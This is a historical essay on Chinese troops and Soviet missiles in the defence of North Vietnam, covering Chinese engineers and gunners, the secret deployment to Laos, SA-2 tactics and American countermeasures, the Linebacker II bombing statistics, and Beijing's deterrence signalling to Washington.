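In April 1965 Le Duan, the Vietnamese party's first secretary and the dominant figure in Hanoi, went to Beijing and asked for volunteer pilots, volunteer fighters, and engineers to build and repair railways, roads and bridges. Liu Shaoqi let the Vietnamese choose the units. The first Chinese troops arrived in June, and by 1969 about 320,000 had served in North Vietnam. Villard divides them into 170,000 engineers and 150,000 anti-aircraft troops. China kept them away from the demilitarised zone, where they might have met American soldiers, though their presence further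 north served as a warning to Washington.

The railway troops worked mainly on the line from Hanoi to the border at Dong Dang, which carried much of the traffic from China. Because China's tracks were wider than Vietnam's metre-gauge ones, the crews laid a third rail so that trains of both kinds could use the line, starting with the stretch between the border and the junction at Kep. They also built bypasses around bridges and the town of Lang Son. A new line from Kep to the steelworks at Thai Nguyen gave trains another route if bombs cut the main line. The CIA's *The Vietnamese Communists' Will to Persist* (1966) describes modern equipment and massive new bridge supports on the Dong Dang line, whereas further south the Vietnamese made do with fords, ferries and bamboo.

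Other engineers built roads and airfields. In May 1965 China agreed to build twelve highways totalling 1,785 kilometres and to finish them in 1966. It is unclear whether China met that date. By December 1967 the CIA estimated that North Vietnam had 11,000 to 13,000 kilometres of road, up from 9,000 to 10,000 in 1965, and at least eight motorable crossings into China, up from five. It concluded that the transport system as a whole could carry more than in 1964, despite over thirty months of bombing.

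American restraint helped keep the Dong Dang line open. Up to mid-1966, American aircraft had attacked it less than most other lines and had stopped through traffic for only a few months in total. In the southern provinces, where the bombing was heaviest, 70,000 to 100,000 Vietnamese in work camps kept the roads open.

### How many Chinese were there at once

The Chinese figure for the peak number of Chinese troops in North Vietnam is 170,000. In December 1967, the CIA estimated that there were at most 34,000 engineers and 16,000 anti-aircraft troops, all north of Hanoi. Vietnamese sources have since claimed only 20,000.

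Rotation explains some of this difference. Sixteen anti-aircraft divisions, averaging about 9,400 men each, served between August 1965 and March 1969. If each division stayed for six months, only about two would have been in the country at any time. That is about 20,000 men, which is close to the CIA's number. If each stayed for a year, there would have been about 40,000 men.

The engineer figures are harder to reconcile. For the peak to reach 170,000 troops with 20,000 to 40,000 gunners present, at least 130,000 of the 170,000 engineers who served during the war must have been there at the same time. That is possible if most engineer units stayed for years, but the CIA would then have missed about three quarters of them on railways it was watching closely from the air. The true peak was probably between 50,000 and 170,000, and the evidence does not allow a narrower range.

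Chinese losses are less disputed. Villard gives more than 1,100 dead and 4,300 wounded in American air strikes, together about one in sixty of those who served. Le Duan told the Chinese that this sacrifice might have saved two or three million Vietnamese lives. That figure is more than a tenth of North Vietnam's population, so he probably meant it as thanks rather than as an estimate.

### Aircraft shot down

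Chinese claims of aircraft shot down cannot be correct if they exceed American losses. According to the CIA, the United States lost 772 fixed-wing aircraft over North Vietnam from the start of 1965 to September 1967, almost 90 percent of them, about 690, to enemy action. These 690 include aircraft shot down by Vietnamese gunners, missile crews and fighter pilots as well as by Chinese gunners.

The CIA counted about 93,000 North Vietnamese in air defence, so its figure of 16,000 Chinese would be 15 percent of the combined force. If the Chinese shot down aircraft in proportion to their numbers, they accounted for about a hundred. They could have shot down more, because they defended the railways north of Hanoi, and raids near Hanoi and Haiphong were far more dangerous for American pilots than raids on the supply routes further south. But even three times as many would be only about 300, and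 a Chinese claim of more than 690 for those years would be impossible.

A smaller claim from Laos is easier to believe. An internal Chinese air force publication, cited in *Chinese soldiers in Laos* (2024), credits two anti-aircraft battalions with shooting down four American aircraft in ten days at Pak Beng in December 1971. All four were slow targets, three of them transport types and one a light observation and attack plane. Chinese veterans also have photographs of identity cards and flight logs taken from wrecks in Laos. A match with American loss records would settle the matter, but neither kind of evidence provides one.

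### Did Chinese labour free Vietnamese soldiers?

The CIA in 1967, and later Shao and Zhang, argued that the Chinese troops freed Vietnamese to fight or to carry supplies south.

North Vietnam's armed forces grew from about 250,000 men in mid-1965 to at least 470,000 in October 1967, an increase of about 220,000, according to the CIA's *Capabilities of the Vietnamese Communists for fighting in South Vietnam* (1967). If each Chinese soldier replaced one Vietnamese soldier, 50,000 Chinese troops would account for 23 percent of that growth, and 170,000 would account for 77 percent. Even the lower number nearly equals the 54,000 North Vietnamese regulars who were then in South Vietnam.

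This calculation assumes that Hanoi would have used the same number of people to do the same work without the Chinese, and would have taken them all from the army. The last assumption is the weakest. About 2.1 million North Vietnamese men were fit for military service, and another 115,000 reached draft age in 1967. Two thirds of the labour force worked in agriculture, where many had too little to do. The CIA estimated that moving 100,000 men out of rice growing would reduce the harvest by only 50,000 tons a year, less than 2 percent. At that rate, replacing 170,000 Chinese with farmers would have reduced it by 85,000 tons, under a fifth of the 450,000 tonnes of food that China agreed to send in 1967.

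North Vietnam had about 300,000 skilled workers, only 3 percent of its civilian labour force, and farmers could not easily replace them. The CIA considered this shortage more serious than any overall shortage of workers. It put the number of Chinese engineers in August 1966 at 25,000 to 45,000. If all of them were skilled, they added 8 to 15 percent to the country's supply of skilled workers. They also had better machinery, so one engineer may have done the work of several Vietnamese labourers.

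The shortage later eased because American bombing had shut down most of North Vietnam's modern industry by the end of 1967, leaving about 30,000 of its best-trained workers idle. That was nearly as many as the Chinese engineers the CIA could identify in the country. The Chinese contribution was therefore probably most valuable in 1965 and 1966, when the bombing was new and Vietnamese repair crews were still learning.

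Hanoi was not short of men when the Chinese troops left. China began to withdraw them after the bombing of the North stopped in November 1968, and finished in July 1970. That spring Hanoi had turned down a Chinese offer of volunteers for construction projects. PAVN sent 14 divisions and 26 independent regiments into its spring offensive in 1972, and by 1975 it had 1.2 million men. None of this shows that the earlier Chinese help was worthless, because the bombing halt had reduced the amount of repair work and the new tracks and roads were still there. Chinese troops probably freed some tens of thousands of Vietnamese, many of them skilled, for other war work, but PAVN could probably have grown nearly as large without them.

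### Fuel and mines in 1972

When the United States mined the northern ports in May 1972, Hanoi needed a new route for its fuel. China built a temporary 159-kilometre pipeline from the border of its Guangxi region into North Vietnam. It may have connected to the line that North Vietnam extended to the frontier. Between 31 May 1972 and 12 February 1973, more than 41.2 million gallons of petrol and diesel crossed from China, according to Shao and Zhang. That is about 120,000 tonnes, or 470 tonnes a day, roughly a sixth of the 2,700 tons a day that the CIA considered the minimum North Vietnam needed to import.

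Fuel was also the cargo that benefited most from a pipeline, because it would otherwise have travelled in tank wagons or lorries, which burned fuel themselves and which American aircraft could hit.

China also sent its navy to clear mines from the approaches to Haiphong. Its ships were poorly equipped for the job, and Beijing thought Hanoi should have asked the Soviet Union instead. The pipeline almost certainly did more than the minesweeping to defeat the blockade, because it worked whether or not the port was open.

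### The secret force in Laos

As the troops in North Vietnam prepared to leave, a second Chinese force was moving into northern Laos. In August 1968 Mao ordered 20,000 soldiers there to build roads for the Pathet Lao, the Laotian communists, and by 1978 more than 100,000 had served. Villard writes that there is no evidence of Chinese troops in Laos, but veterans began to publish memoirs in 2004, and President Xi Jinping acknowledged the deployment in 2017. The evidence was slow to appear because Beijing had sworn the soldiers to secrecy. *Chinese soldiers in Laos* relies mostly on those memoirs and on interviews because the Chinese archives are still closed, so its account is stronger on daily life than on strategy.

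The army took great care to hide the operation. Recruits who joined in December 1969 trained for two months in Yunnan before their officers told them where they were going. They packed away their uniforms with farewell letters to their families. Engineers then wore plain grey clothes, combat troops wore Pathet Lao uniforms, and every unit used a code name. Companies usually stayed for one to two years. Disease was a constant problem. The army opened ten field hospitals and issued each man two kilograms of white sugar a month, believing that it prevented hepatitis.

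Chinese crews built 822 kilometres of road, including a stretch from 1962–63, and anti-aircraft units guarded them. On 14 May 1971 American F-4 fighter-bombers attacked the guns at Muang Khoua, where about 1,000 Chinese combat troops protected a junction for supplies to Laos and North Vietnam. One veteran remembered hundreds of dead and wounded, and another remembered an order to build dozens of coffins. Xi put the number of Chinese dead in Laos at more than 200, so this raid may have caused a large share of the deaths.

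The roads did little directly for the war in South Vietnam because they ran through the far north, a long way from the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Hanoi did not want the Chinese any closer. The two armies kept to separate zones, and Chinese soldiers had orders not to give opinions if Vietnamese people brought up politics.

China's indirect effect on the Trail was larger. Between 1964 and 1966 China supplied the Pathet Lao with 24,000 guns and 600 artillery pieces, and one Chinese transport officer recalled that even the Pathet Lao's towels came from China. A stronger Pathet Lao made it harder for the royal government in Vientiane to interfere with the Trail. But North Vietnamese advisers and troops had been doing the same job in Laos for years before the Chinese arrived in force. Most of the Chinese roads served the Laotian war and Beijing's own interests on its border, and Chinese crews kept building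 them until April 1978, three years after Saigon fell.

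## Soviet missiles, fighters and the air defence of North Vietnam

Chinese gunners guarded the northern railways, but North Vietnam's radar-guided missiles and best fighters came from the Soviet Union. Until 1965 Soviet aid to Hanoi was small, averaging about $35 million a year according to the CIA's *The Dimensions of Soviet Aid to North Vietnam*, and most of it was economic.

Soviet policy changed after Nikita Khrushchev, who had kept his distance from the war, fell from power in October 1964. On 17 November the Politburo decided to send aircraft, radar, artillery, air defence systems and Soviet personnel, according to Drenkowski and Grau's *Patterns and Predictability*. The new premier, Aleksei Kosygin, visited Hanoi in February 1965 and was still there when American aircraft bombed the North. By early April American reconnaissance had spotted the first missile site under construction.

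### What Moscow sent

In February 1967 the CIA's *Backstopper for Briefings Communist Aid to North Vietnam* valued Soviet military aid at $70 million for 1953–64, $225 million for 1965 and $175 million for 1966. Soviet economic aid was $85 million in 1965 and $150 million in 1966. The agency later put Soviet military aid from 1965 to mid-1967 at $830 million. Either more arrived in the first half of 1967 than in the previous two years together, or the analysts had raised their earlier estimates. Their figure for Chinese military aid also more than doubled between the two reports, which suggests that at least part of the increase was revision. For 1972, the CIA's *Soviet Military Assistance to North Vietnam* put military aid from all of Hanoi's patrons at perhaps $500 million, about two thirds of it Soviet.

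About 15,000 Soviet personnel served in Indochina, roughly a twentieth of the number of Chinese troops who served in North Vietnam. Most were advisers, and air defence officers were the largest group. They wore North Vietnamese uniforms and mainly taught Vietnamese crews to use the equipment, though some fought. The US intelligence estimate *Soviet Attitudes and Intentions Toward the Vietnam War* (May 1967) judged that Moscow could not feasibly commit its own combat forces on any serious scale.

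Nguyen Van Phiet, a missile officer interviewed for Smithsonian magazine's *The Missile Men of North Vietnam*, went to the Soviet Union for training in 1965 with about 1,000 other Vietnamese. They studied for nine months, fourteen hours a day and seven days a week, and learned enough Russian to talk to their instructors. Crews on that schedule could not have been ready by July 1965, when a missile first hit an American aircraft, so Soviet soldiers probably fired it.

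### How an SA-2 battery shot at an aircraft

The missile was the SA-2, which Soviet forces had used in 1960 to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane. It was about 35 feet long, and pilots compared it to a flying telephone pole. A battalion had six launchers, a dozen spare missiles, two radars, a computer and generators, all of which some 25 vehicles could carry. Nalty, in *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam*, a US Air Force history, describes an engagement in detail, and the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *SA-2 Surface-to-Air Missile* adds some particulars:

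1. **Search.** A long-range radar, which the Americans called Spoon Rest, detected aircraft 70 to 100 miles away and passed their position to the battalion's computer.
2. **Tracking.** At about 35 nautical miles a second radar, Fan Song, took over. One of its antennas swept from side to side to find the target's bearing and range, while the other swept up and down to find its elevation. Fan Song could follow several aircraft at once but could guide missiles against only one.
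3. **Launch.** The crew needed about 75 seconds to acquire a target, lock on and fire. Some 30 to 40 seconds before launch, they doubled the rate of the radar's pulses to get a sharper image. A solid-fuel booster then carried the missile up for about six seconds, during which it did not steer.
4. **Command guidance.** The missile could not find the target by itself. It carried a beacon that let Fan Song track it alongside the aircraft. The computer worked out where the two paths should meet, and a transmitter on the ground sent steering commands.
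5. **Detonation.** About 23 seconds after launch, when the missile was some 1,000 feet from the meeting point, a command from the ground armed the warhead. A small radar in the fuse set it off near the aircraft. The blast could destroy a target 150 to 200 feet away. A missile that missed blew itself up about a minute after launch.

This design had several weaknesses. The missile was useless within about five nautical miles of the launcher and, in 1965, against aircraft below 3,000 feet. The change in the radar's pulses warned any pilot who had the right receiver. Above all, Soviet engineers had built the SA-2 to hit high-flying bombers that could not dodge, but its usual targets before 1972 were more agile fighter-bombers.

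On 24 July 1965 four F-4 fighters were flying at 23,000 feet west of Hanoi when two missiles came up through the clouds. One destroyed an F-4 and damaged the other three. The Americans had watched the missile sites being built for more than three months, but the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had refused to let the air force attack them, partly because he feared killing Soviet technicians. One of his assistants, John McNaughton, had thought Hanoi would never use the missiles. RealClearHistory's *'Take It Down!' and Wild Weasels in Vietnam* (2021) quotes him calling them "just a political ploy by the Russians to appease Hanoi".

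By the time of the retaliatory strike three days later, the battalion had moved away and left dummy missiles with anti-aircraft guns hidden around them. The guns shot down at least three of the attacking aircraft, and two more collided.

### Missiles above, guns below

In Rolling Thunder Remembered's *Russian Surface to Air Missile (SAM) Brief History*, an F-105 pilot recalls that before the missiles arrived, the fighter-bombers could approach their targets at 18,000 feet with little trouble. The SA-2 made that height dangerous, so pilots flew lower and came within range of far more guns. The 37 mm gun reached 5,500 feet, and a 57 mm gun with radar reached nearly 20,000. When aircraft came in too low and fast to track, gunners fired a barrage across their expected route. North Vietnamese manuals called for a trained platoon to fire 1,000 rifle rounds in five seconds.

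Between March and December 1965, 57 mm guns and lighter weapons caused 90 percent of American losses. Werrell's history of ground-based air defence, *Archie to SAM*, counts about 1,100 American aircraft shot down over North Vietnam during the whole war. Guns accounted for 72 percent, missiles for 19 percent and fighters for 8 percent.

Kopp (2010), in *Surface to Air Missile Effectiveness in Past Conflicts*, argues that such shares understate the missiles' effect, because many of the pilots shot down by guns were flying low to avoid missiles or were attacking missile sites. Kopp concludes that missiles were the most effective single part of the system. The reasoning is sound, but it is hard to say how many of the losses to guns it explains, because the guns were already deadly without the missiles. On 2 March 1965, months before the first SA-2 was ready, gunners shot down four of the 130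 aircraft in the opening raid of Rolling Thunder. That 3 percent loss rate was higher than the B-52s' rate against massed missiles in 1972.

Fighters made up the third layer. In April 1965 pilots flying the Soviet-designed MiG-17 shot down two F-105s, and by the end of the year North Vietnam also had the supersonic MiG-21. Ground controllers, whose radar network could follow an F-105 all the way from north-eastern Thailand, directed the MiG pilots to make one fast pass and leave. A fighter-bomber with a full load was too heavy to fight a MiG, so its pilot often had to drop his bombs early to escape, which spared the target even if the MiG hit nothing. The number of bombs the Americans wasted this way is much harder to establish than the number of aircraft they lost.

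The MiGs also had a sanctuary. Washington barred attacks on their airfields until 1967, and after that many of the aircraft retreated to China. In the spring of 1968 American intelligence found as few as fifteen MiGs flying from North Vietnamese fields and more than 100 at bases across the border. In China the force could recover from defeats such as the ambush of January 1967, in which American pilots destroyed seven MiG-21s, half of North Vietnam's fleet of that type, without losing an aircraft.

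### Measures and countermeasures

American pilots soon learned to dodge the missiles. A pilot who saw one coming dived towards it, waited for it to turn after him, and then pulled up too sharply for it to follow. Under air force rules, pilots were not to fly just above clouds, which could hide a launch and leave them too little time to dodge. Later, cockpit receivers warned them when a radar was tracking them.

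Soviet officers studied these methods closely. The CIA's *Military Thought (USSR)* (1973) is a translation of a secret 1967 article by General S. F. Vikhor, a deputy commander of the Soviet air defence missile troops. He found that 70 to 80 percent of pilots who received a launch warning began to evade within two to eight seconds. A dive either took the aircraft out of the missile's reach or made the radar's tracking errors three to five times larger. Vietnamese crews therefore held their fire until the target was close, which left it less time to escape but also let some aircraft reach the dead zone around the launcher.

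Jamming was the second American answer. At first, specialised aircraft flew near a raid and jammed the radars with noise, but the defenders moved missile battalions forward and forced these aircraft to stay farther away. In January 1967 the air force began to hang jamming pods under its fighter-bombers, which allowed formations to fly at 10,000 to 17,000 feet, above the reach of the lighter guns. During the first nine months of that year the air force lost five pod-equipped aircraft in the most heavily defended area, around Hanoi and Haiphong. The navy, which did not use the pods, lost about twenty there. The comparison is rough because it does not account for the number of flights, but the missiles' share of air force losses in the area also fell, from half to about 16 percent.

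The defenders could partly counter the pods. They could fire at the source of the jamming, which gave them the target's direction but not its range. From the autumn of 1967 they also aimed some missiles by eye, a method that no electronic device could jam but that required clear weather.

The Americans also tried to destroy the radars. From late 1965 crews known as Wild Weasels flew ahead of the bombers to provoke the missile batteries and attack them, and in the spring of 1966 they received the Shrike, a missile that homed in on radar signals. Operators learned to turn the antenna smoothly aside and stop transmitting, so that the Shrike drifted off course. The Shrike's success rate fell from 28 percent of launches in 1966 to 18 percent in early 1967. Sometimes operators switched on a radar just to draw a Shrike, then shut it down. A later American missile stored the location of the signal's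 source, but it was unreliable and in short supply.

Vietnamese crews also avoided attack by hiding and moving. They could pack up a site in about four hours. They camouflaged the vans with branches, left the grass on the tracks and wetted the ground around the launchers to keep down the dust. Special engineer units built dummy sites and imitated launches with smoke pots and explosives. Vikhor estimated that a quarter of American strikes on missile sites hit dummies or places the crews had already left.

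Those strikes achieved less than the attackers believed. In the first nine months of 1966, American pilots claimed to have destroyed 25 sites and damaged another 25. Vikhor listed far fewer permanent losses from more than 140 strikes over a period that ran into 1967: several guidance radars, about 65 missiles, and just over ten launchers and loading vehicles. But he admitted that damage had put battalions out of action dozens of times, for periods of a few days to three months.

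Early on, the defenders' battalions moved widely and fired from ambush, which also raised morale in remote provinces. But in mid-1966 American aircraft bombed the fuel depots at Hanoi and Haiphong without effective opposition, because more than half of the usable battalions were over 120 kilometres away. Most of the force then concentrated around the two cities.

Control of the missile battalions remained poor. Each battalion largely chose its own targets, and its accuracy fell by roughly half during dense raids. In November 1966 six battalions fired twelve missiles at two unmanned reconnaissance aircraft, eight of them at wreckage already falling. Some crews shot down their own side's MiGs. Crews that turned off their radar to survive a Shrike anti-radar missile could no longer guide their own missiles, so a Wild Weasel aircraft could protect a raid without hitting anything.

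### How many missiles for each aircraft?

American airmen reported between 5,366 and 6,037 missiles from July 1965 to the end of March 1968, and the United States attributed the loss of 115 to 128 aircraft to them. The average was about 47 missiles for each aircraft lost, but the missiles became much less effective over the period. Werrell based these figures on a 1968 Pacific Fleet staff study, a 1974 Tactical Air Command summary and a 1976 study by the Center for Naval Analyses.

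| Period | Missiles per aircraft shot down, by American counts |
|---|---|
| 1965 | almost 18 |
| 1966 | 35 |
| 1967 | 57 |
| January–March 1968 | 107 |
| 1972, before December | about 60 (2,750 missiles, 46 aircraft) |
| December 1972 | about 71 (1,285 missiles, 18 aircraft) |

The communist figures are very different. Vikhor credited the missile troops with shooting down about 530 aircraft by September 1967, and with one aircraft for every 1.25 missiles fired in the early ambushes. The United States lost roughly 690 aircraft to enemy action over the North in nearly the same period, so his total would leave only about 160 for the MiGs and thousands of guns. It probably includes drones, which counts of manned aircraft leave out, but he said that up to 80 percent of the aircraft, or as many as 424, were modern fighter-bombers and carrier attack aircraft.

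A larger figure, 1,046 aircraft shot down by missiles over the whole war, is cited as the Vietnamese claim, usually without a primary source. It usually appears with a rate of about six missiles per aircraft, which implies that the defenders fired only about 6,300 missiles, while the Americans counted more than 9,000. The bigger problem is that 1,046 is 95 percent of all the American aircraft shot down over the North, including those lost to guns and fighters.

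Errors on the two sides pushed the ratio in opposite directions. When several batteries and gun crews fired at the same aircraft, each could claim it in good faith, and some aircraft that seemed to be hit flew home. Several American crews might report the same missile, and their electronic receivers sometimes picked up launch signals from batteries that never fired. The American loss figures are the most reliable of these numbers because an air force knows which of its aircraft did not return, though it may be wrong about the cause.

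Individual claims like Phiet's are hard to check. He told Smithsonian's reporter that he had fired 89 missiles and hit 21 aircraft, or about one for every four missiles. He dated his first hit, on an F-105, to 22 October 1966. American records list no F-105 lost over the North that day, but one exploded south of Hanoi the day before. He may well have hit that one and misremembered the date.

Soviet advisers told Vietnamese crews that a missile cost about $100,000. An F-4 cost about $2 million, so the missiles fired for each aircraft shot down in 1965 cost roughly as much as the aircraft. By early 1968 they cost more than five times as much. Because Moscow paid for the missiles, Hanoi could afford to use them at a rate that would have made no sense if it had been buying them.

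### The missiles in 1972

In 1972 PAVN also used Soviet missiles on the southern battlefield. Its troops in the spring offensive had the SA-7, a heat-seeking missile that one soldier could carry and fire from the shoulder. Between late April and the start of September they fired 351 and shot down 17 aeroplanes and nine helicopters. They needed fewer than two missiles for each helicopter and ten for each slow aeroplane, but 135 for the one F-4 they hit. American pilots dropped flares as decoys. They also flew higher and faster, which made their attacks less accurate. The slow A-1 attack aircraft had to leave the battle.

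The largest test of the SA-2 came in December. Peace talks had stalled, and President Nixon sent B-52s, bombers built for nuclear war, against Hanoi and Haiphong in Operation Linebacker II. The table combines raid sizes from Drenkowski and Grau and from Nalty with Nalty's counts of missiles and losses.

| Night of | B-52s sent | Missiles, by American count | B-52s lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December | 121–129 | 164 | 3 |
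| 19 December | 93 | 182 | 0 |
| 20 December | 72–99 | 221 | 6 |
| 21 December | 30 | 40 | 2 |
| 22 December | 30 | 43 | 0 |
| 23 December | 30 | 4 | 0 |
| 24 December | 30 | 16 | 0 |
| 26 December | 120 | 68 | 2 |
| 27 December | 60 | 73 | 2 |
| 28 December | 60 | 48 | 0 |
| 29 December | 60 | 23 | 0 |

For the first three nights the bombers followed nearly the same route and turned sharply after dropping their bombs. Planners wanted them out of missile range quickly, but the steep bank pointed their jamming antennas away from the radars below. Missile crews learned to fire at the turn. Other aircraft had dropped chaff, metal strips that produce false radar echoes, but strong winds scattered it. On 20 December only four of the 27 bomber groups meant to have chaff cover had it when they released their bombs.

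The Americans then sent smaller raids, varied the routes and spread the chaff more widely. On 26 December, after a one-day pause, 120 bombers attacked ten targets within fifteen minutes from several directions. Both B-52s lost that night belonged to groups of three whose shared jamming was weaker because one aircraft had turned back. The next day North Vietnam offered to resume negotiations.

Colonel-General Anatoliy Khyupenen, who headed the Soviet air defence advisers in Hanoi, directed a report on the battle. It credits the missile troops with shooting down 54 aircraft, including 31 B-52s. According to Werrell, the United States lost 27 aircraft of all types to all causes, 15 of them B-52s. Drenkowski, who flew B-52s in the war, and Grau suspect that the number of B-52s lost was closer to 22 to 27, counting those that landed but never flew again. Even so, the Soviet claims grew less accurate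 as the battle went on. They list four bombers for the first two nights, when American records show three, and six for 26 December, when American records show two.

The report is more useful on missiles. It lists 244 fired at B-52s and an average of 3.3 for each of the 23 other aircraft claimed, or about 320 altogether. American counts range from 882 to 1,285. Drenkowski and Grau think the Soviet count is probably accurate, because Moscow had to replace the missiles the crews used. If both that count and the American figure of 18 aircraft lost to missiles are right, the crews needed about 18 missiles for each aircraft shot down, the same as in 1965.

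American intelligence believed that the defenders had almost run out of missiles by 29 December, which counts against the lower figure of 320 fired. The report lists 36 missile battalions, which would have held about 650 missiles at the normal eighteen each. Firing 320 would have used up their missiles only if stocks were already low after the summer's fighting.

Khyupenen's team acknowledged that crews followed the rule of firing three missiles at each target in only five of 135 engagements with B-52s. They claimed a bomber in four of those five, compared with 23 of the 99 in which they fired two. Some crews were so afraid of the Shrike that they tried to fire without turning on their radar, and so could not find targets through the jamming. A better method was to transmit for five to seven seconds before launch, switch off, and switch on again for the last 15 to 18 seconds of the missile's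 flight. The report claims three bombers from seven such attempts.

The fighters contributed little. North Vietnam had 187, but could use only 47 in combat, and only 18 of its pilots had trained for night flying. The fighters flew 31 sorties. The report credits them with shooting down two B-52s, but Nalty and Werrell attribute every B-52 loss to missiles.

### What the defences cost the attackers

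American losses were heaviest over North Vietnam, where the defences were strongest. In 1965 only 20 percent of American sorties over Indochina went to the North, but 62 percent of combat losses occurred there. The defences also made bombing less accurate. After heavy losses at low altitude, pilots began their dives from 15,000 to 20,000 feet and made only one pass. By one estimate, the average miss grew from under 300 feet to over 500.

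The defences also forced the US Air Force to use many aircraft for support instead of attack. Between April and October 1972 it flew 9,315 sorties over the North, and only a quarter of them attacked enemy installations. The rest were flown to escort other aircraft, jam radar, lay chaff or hunt missile batteries. These figures leave out tankers and reconnaissance aircraft. In one raid on Hanoi that December, 42 aircraft entered North Vietnamese airspace to protect 24 B-52s, and about 20 more supported them from outside it.

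The United States could sustain these losses, and the defences never kept its aircraft out of North Vietnam's airspace. Guided bombs eventually reduced the number of aircraft it had to risk. The bridge at Thanh Hoa, on the route south from Hanoi, had survived 871 sorties in which eleven aircraft were lost. On 13 May 1972 four flights of F-4s brought down its western span with guided bombs, and all of them returned.

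## How the risk of war with China limited American escalation

Fear of war with China ruled out some American attacks on North Vietnam, above all a ground invasion. Missiles and guns inflicted heavy losses on the Americans but did not stop them from attacking.

A patron can protect its client in this way without fighting. Before each escalation, the enemy has to weigh the possible gain against the harm it would suffer in a war with the patron, multiplied by the chance of that war. If the harm would be five times the gain, a one-in-five chance of war is enough to cancel the gain, so the patron doesn't need to convince the enemy that it will certainly fight. But it does need to show roughly which attacks would bring it into the war, and the enemy may conclude that it can safely make all the others.

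### The precedent of Korea

In the autumn of 1950 American-led forces drove back a North Korean invasion of South Korea, crossed the 38th parallel and advanced towards China. Beijing had warned Washington through India's ambassador that it would not stand by, but President Truman's government did not believe it. On 27 November Chinese troops attacked in large numbers and drove the Americans out of most of North Korea. The war went on until July 1953 and ended with the front near the 38th parallel, where it had begun.

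Walton (2002) argues in *Washington Deterred* that the memory of China's intervention in Korea in 1950 influenced every American decision about escalation in Vietnam. Dean Rusk, Johnson's secretary of state, had overseen Far Eastern affairs at the State Department that year. Johnson once said that he did not want to fight "two hundred million Chinese coming down those trails".

### What China promised Hanoi

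Mao made his most generous promises before the United States bombed the North. On 24 June 1964 he told General Van Tien Dung, PAVN's chief of staff, that Chinese forces would cross the border as "volunteers" if the Americans attacked North Vietnam. A month later he assured another Vietnamese delegation that such an attack would no longer be a matter for Vietnam alone.

The American air strikes that August made Mao more careful. On the 13th, according to Shao and Zhang, he told Le Duan that the Chinese General Staff was too eager to send troops. He asked where they would operate and how they would deal with the language barrier. He got no clear answers and said that for now they would go only to China's border provinces. *77 Conversations Between Chinese and Foreign Leaders on the Wars in Indochina* (Westad, Chen and colleagues, 1998) adds that Mao thought the reported second attack in the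 Gulf of Tonkin was an American mistake. He told Le Duan that "because no one wants to fight a war, there will be no war".

In October Mao advised Pham Van Dong, now North Vietnam's prime minister, on how to meet an invasion. Mao said PAVN should fortify the coast but let the Americans come inland if they were determined to, and keep its main force out of a head-on battle. He evidently expected the Vietnamese to do the early fighting themselves.

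In early June 1965, after Rolling Thunder had begun, Dung and Luo Ruiqing, China's chief of staff, worked out more exact terms between the two armies, agreeing on a Chinese response to each level of American escalation. The first two columns of the table follow Zhai's *Beijing and the Vietnam Conflict, 1964-1965* (2014).

| American action | Agreed Chinese response | What happened |
|---|---|---|
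| The war continues as it stood in June 1965 | China provides whatever support Hanoi needs, and Hanoi does the fighting | The war in the North stayed at this level |
| The US navy and air force support a South Vietnamese attack on the North | China sends naval and air forces | South Vietnam made raids but did not invade |
| American ground forces attack the North | The Chinese army acts as Hanoi's strategic reserve and fights "whenever necessary" | The United States never invaded |

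The last promise left much to Beijing's judgement. Villard, in his HistoryNet article, adds a geographical distinction that is not in the June terms. China would send more aid but leave the fighting to PAVN if the Americans invaded only the southern part of North Vietnam. Mao was prepared to send combat units if they entered the northern part or bombed southern China.

China soon broke its promise to send volunteer pilots. Le Duan had asked for them in April, hoping they would defend Hanoi and keep American bombing south of the 20th or 19th parallel. In June, Dung and Luo discussed three ways of using them, including flights from Chinese bases. According to a Vietnamese government paper of 1979, the Chinese General Staff told Hanoi on 16 July that the time was "not appropriate". Vietnam published the paper in the year it fought a war with China, but Zhai agrees that the pilots never came.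 He suggests that China's air force was too weak and that Beijing wanted to avoid a direct clash with the United States.

### How the warnings reached Washington

China's signals to the Americans were contradictory at first. BRACERS's *Record Detail for 64491* (2014), from the catalogue of Bertrand Russell's papers, quotes a letter of 6 June 1964 from Chen Yi, China's foreign minister, to his North Vietnamese counterpart. Chen warned that the Chinese people could not be expected to "look on with folded arms" if anyone attacked North Vietnam.

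On 9 January 1965 Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that the Chinese liked to talk big but would not send troops out. He called his earlier remarks about sending them "empty talk". He also said China and the United States would not go to war unless American troops attacked China. Two days later China's Central Military Commission ordered its forces not to fire on American aircraft that entered Chinese airspace. Anyone in Washington who wanted to bomb North Vietnam could have taken the interview as encouragement. Mao probably did not see the danger, because he told Snow he was confident the Americans would not extend the war to the North.

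By April he had changed his mind. After American aircraft flew over the Chinese island of Hainan on the 8th and 9th, he cancelled the January order and told his forces to attack any that did so again. A week earlier, on 2 April, Zhou Enlai had asked Pakistan's president, Ayub Khan, who was due to visit the United States, to deliver a warning. Zhou repeated it to other foreign visitors that spring, usually as four points:

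1. China would not start a war with the United States. Zhou's evidence was Taiwan, which China claimed but had not tried to take by force from under American protection.
2. China would do what it said it would do, as it had in Korea.
3. China was prepared for war.
4. If the United States bombed China, the war would have no boundaries. The Americans could not expect to fight only in the air, because China would reply on the ground, possibly in other countries.

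Zhou reminded Ayub that the Americans had ignored the warning China sent through India in 1950. Ayub's trip was then postponed, so on 31 May Chen Yi gave the message to Donald Hopson, Britain's chargé d'affaires in Beijing. The British passed it to Washington. *Informing the Enemy* (Hershberg and Chen, 2005) treats the 1965 exchanges as signalling between Beijing and Washington, which had no diplomatic relations. American analysts noticed the signalling, and on 9 June the CIA's research staff completed *The Sino-Vietnamese Effort to Limit American Actions in the Vietnam War* (1965).

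Washington was also sending reassurances to Beijing. Zhou told Ayub that American diplomats had said, at the regular Sino-American talks in Warsaw, that the United States had no intention of fighting China. Washington had told the British the same. *Sino-American Relations and the Vietnam War, 1964–66* argues that the two sides reached a tacit understanding to limit their involvement. This fairly describes how they behaved, although neither could be sure the other would keep to the understanding.

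The Chinese troops who entered North Vietnam from June 1965 made the warnings more believable. Zhai cites the political scientist Allen Whiting, who pointed out that the troops wore regular uniforms and that Beijing meant American intelligence to detect them. They built a base with nearly 200 buildings and a large runway at Yen Bai, northwest of Hanoi. North Vietnam's government could have retreated there, or a Chinese army could have used it to assemble. The CIA probably saw only part of the Chinese force, but that was enough to worry Washington.

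### What the Americans left alone

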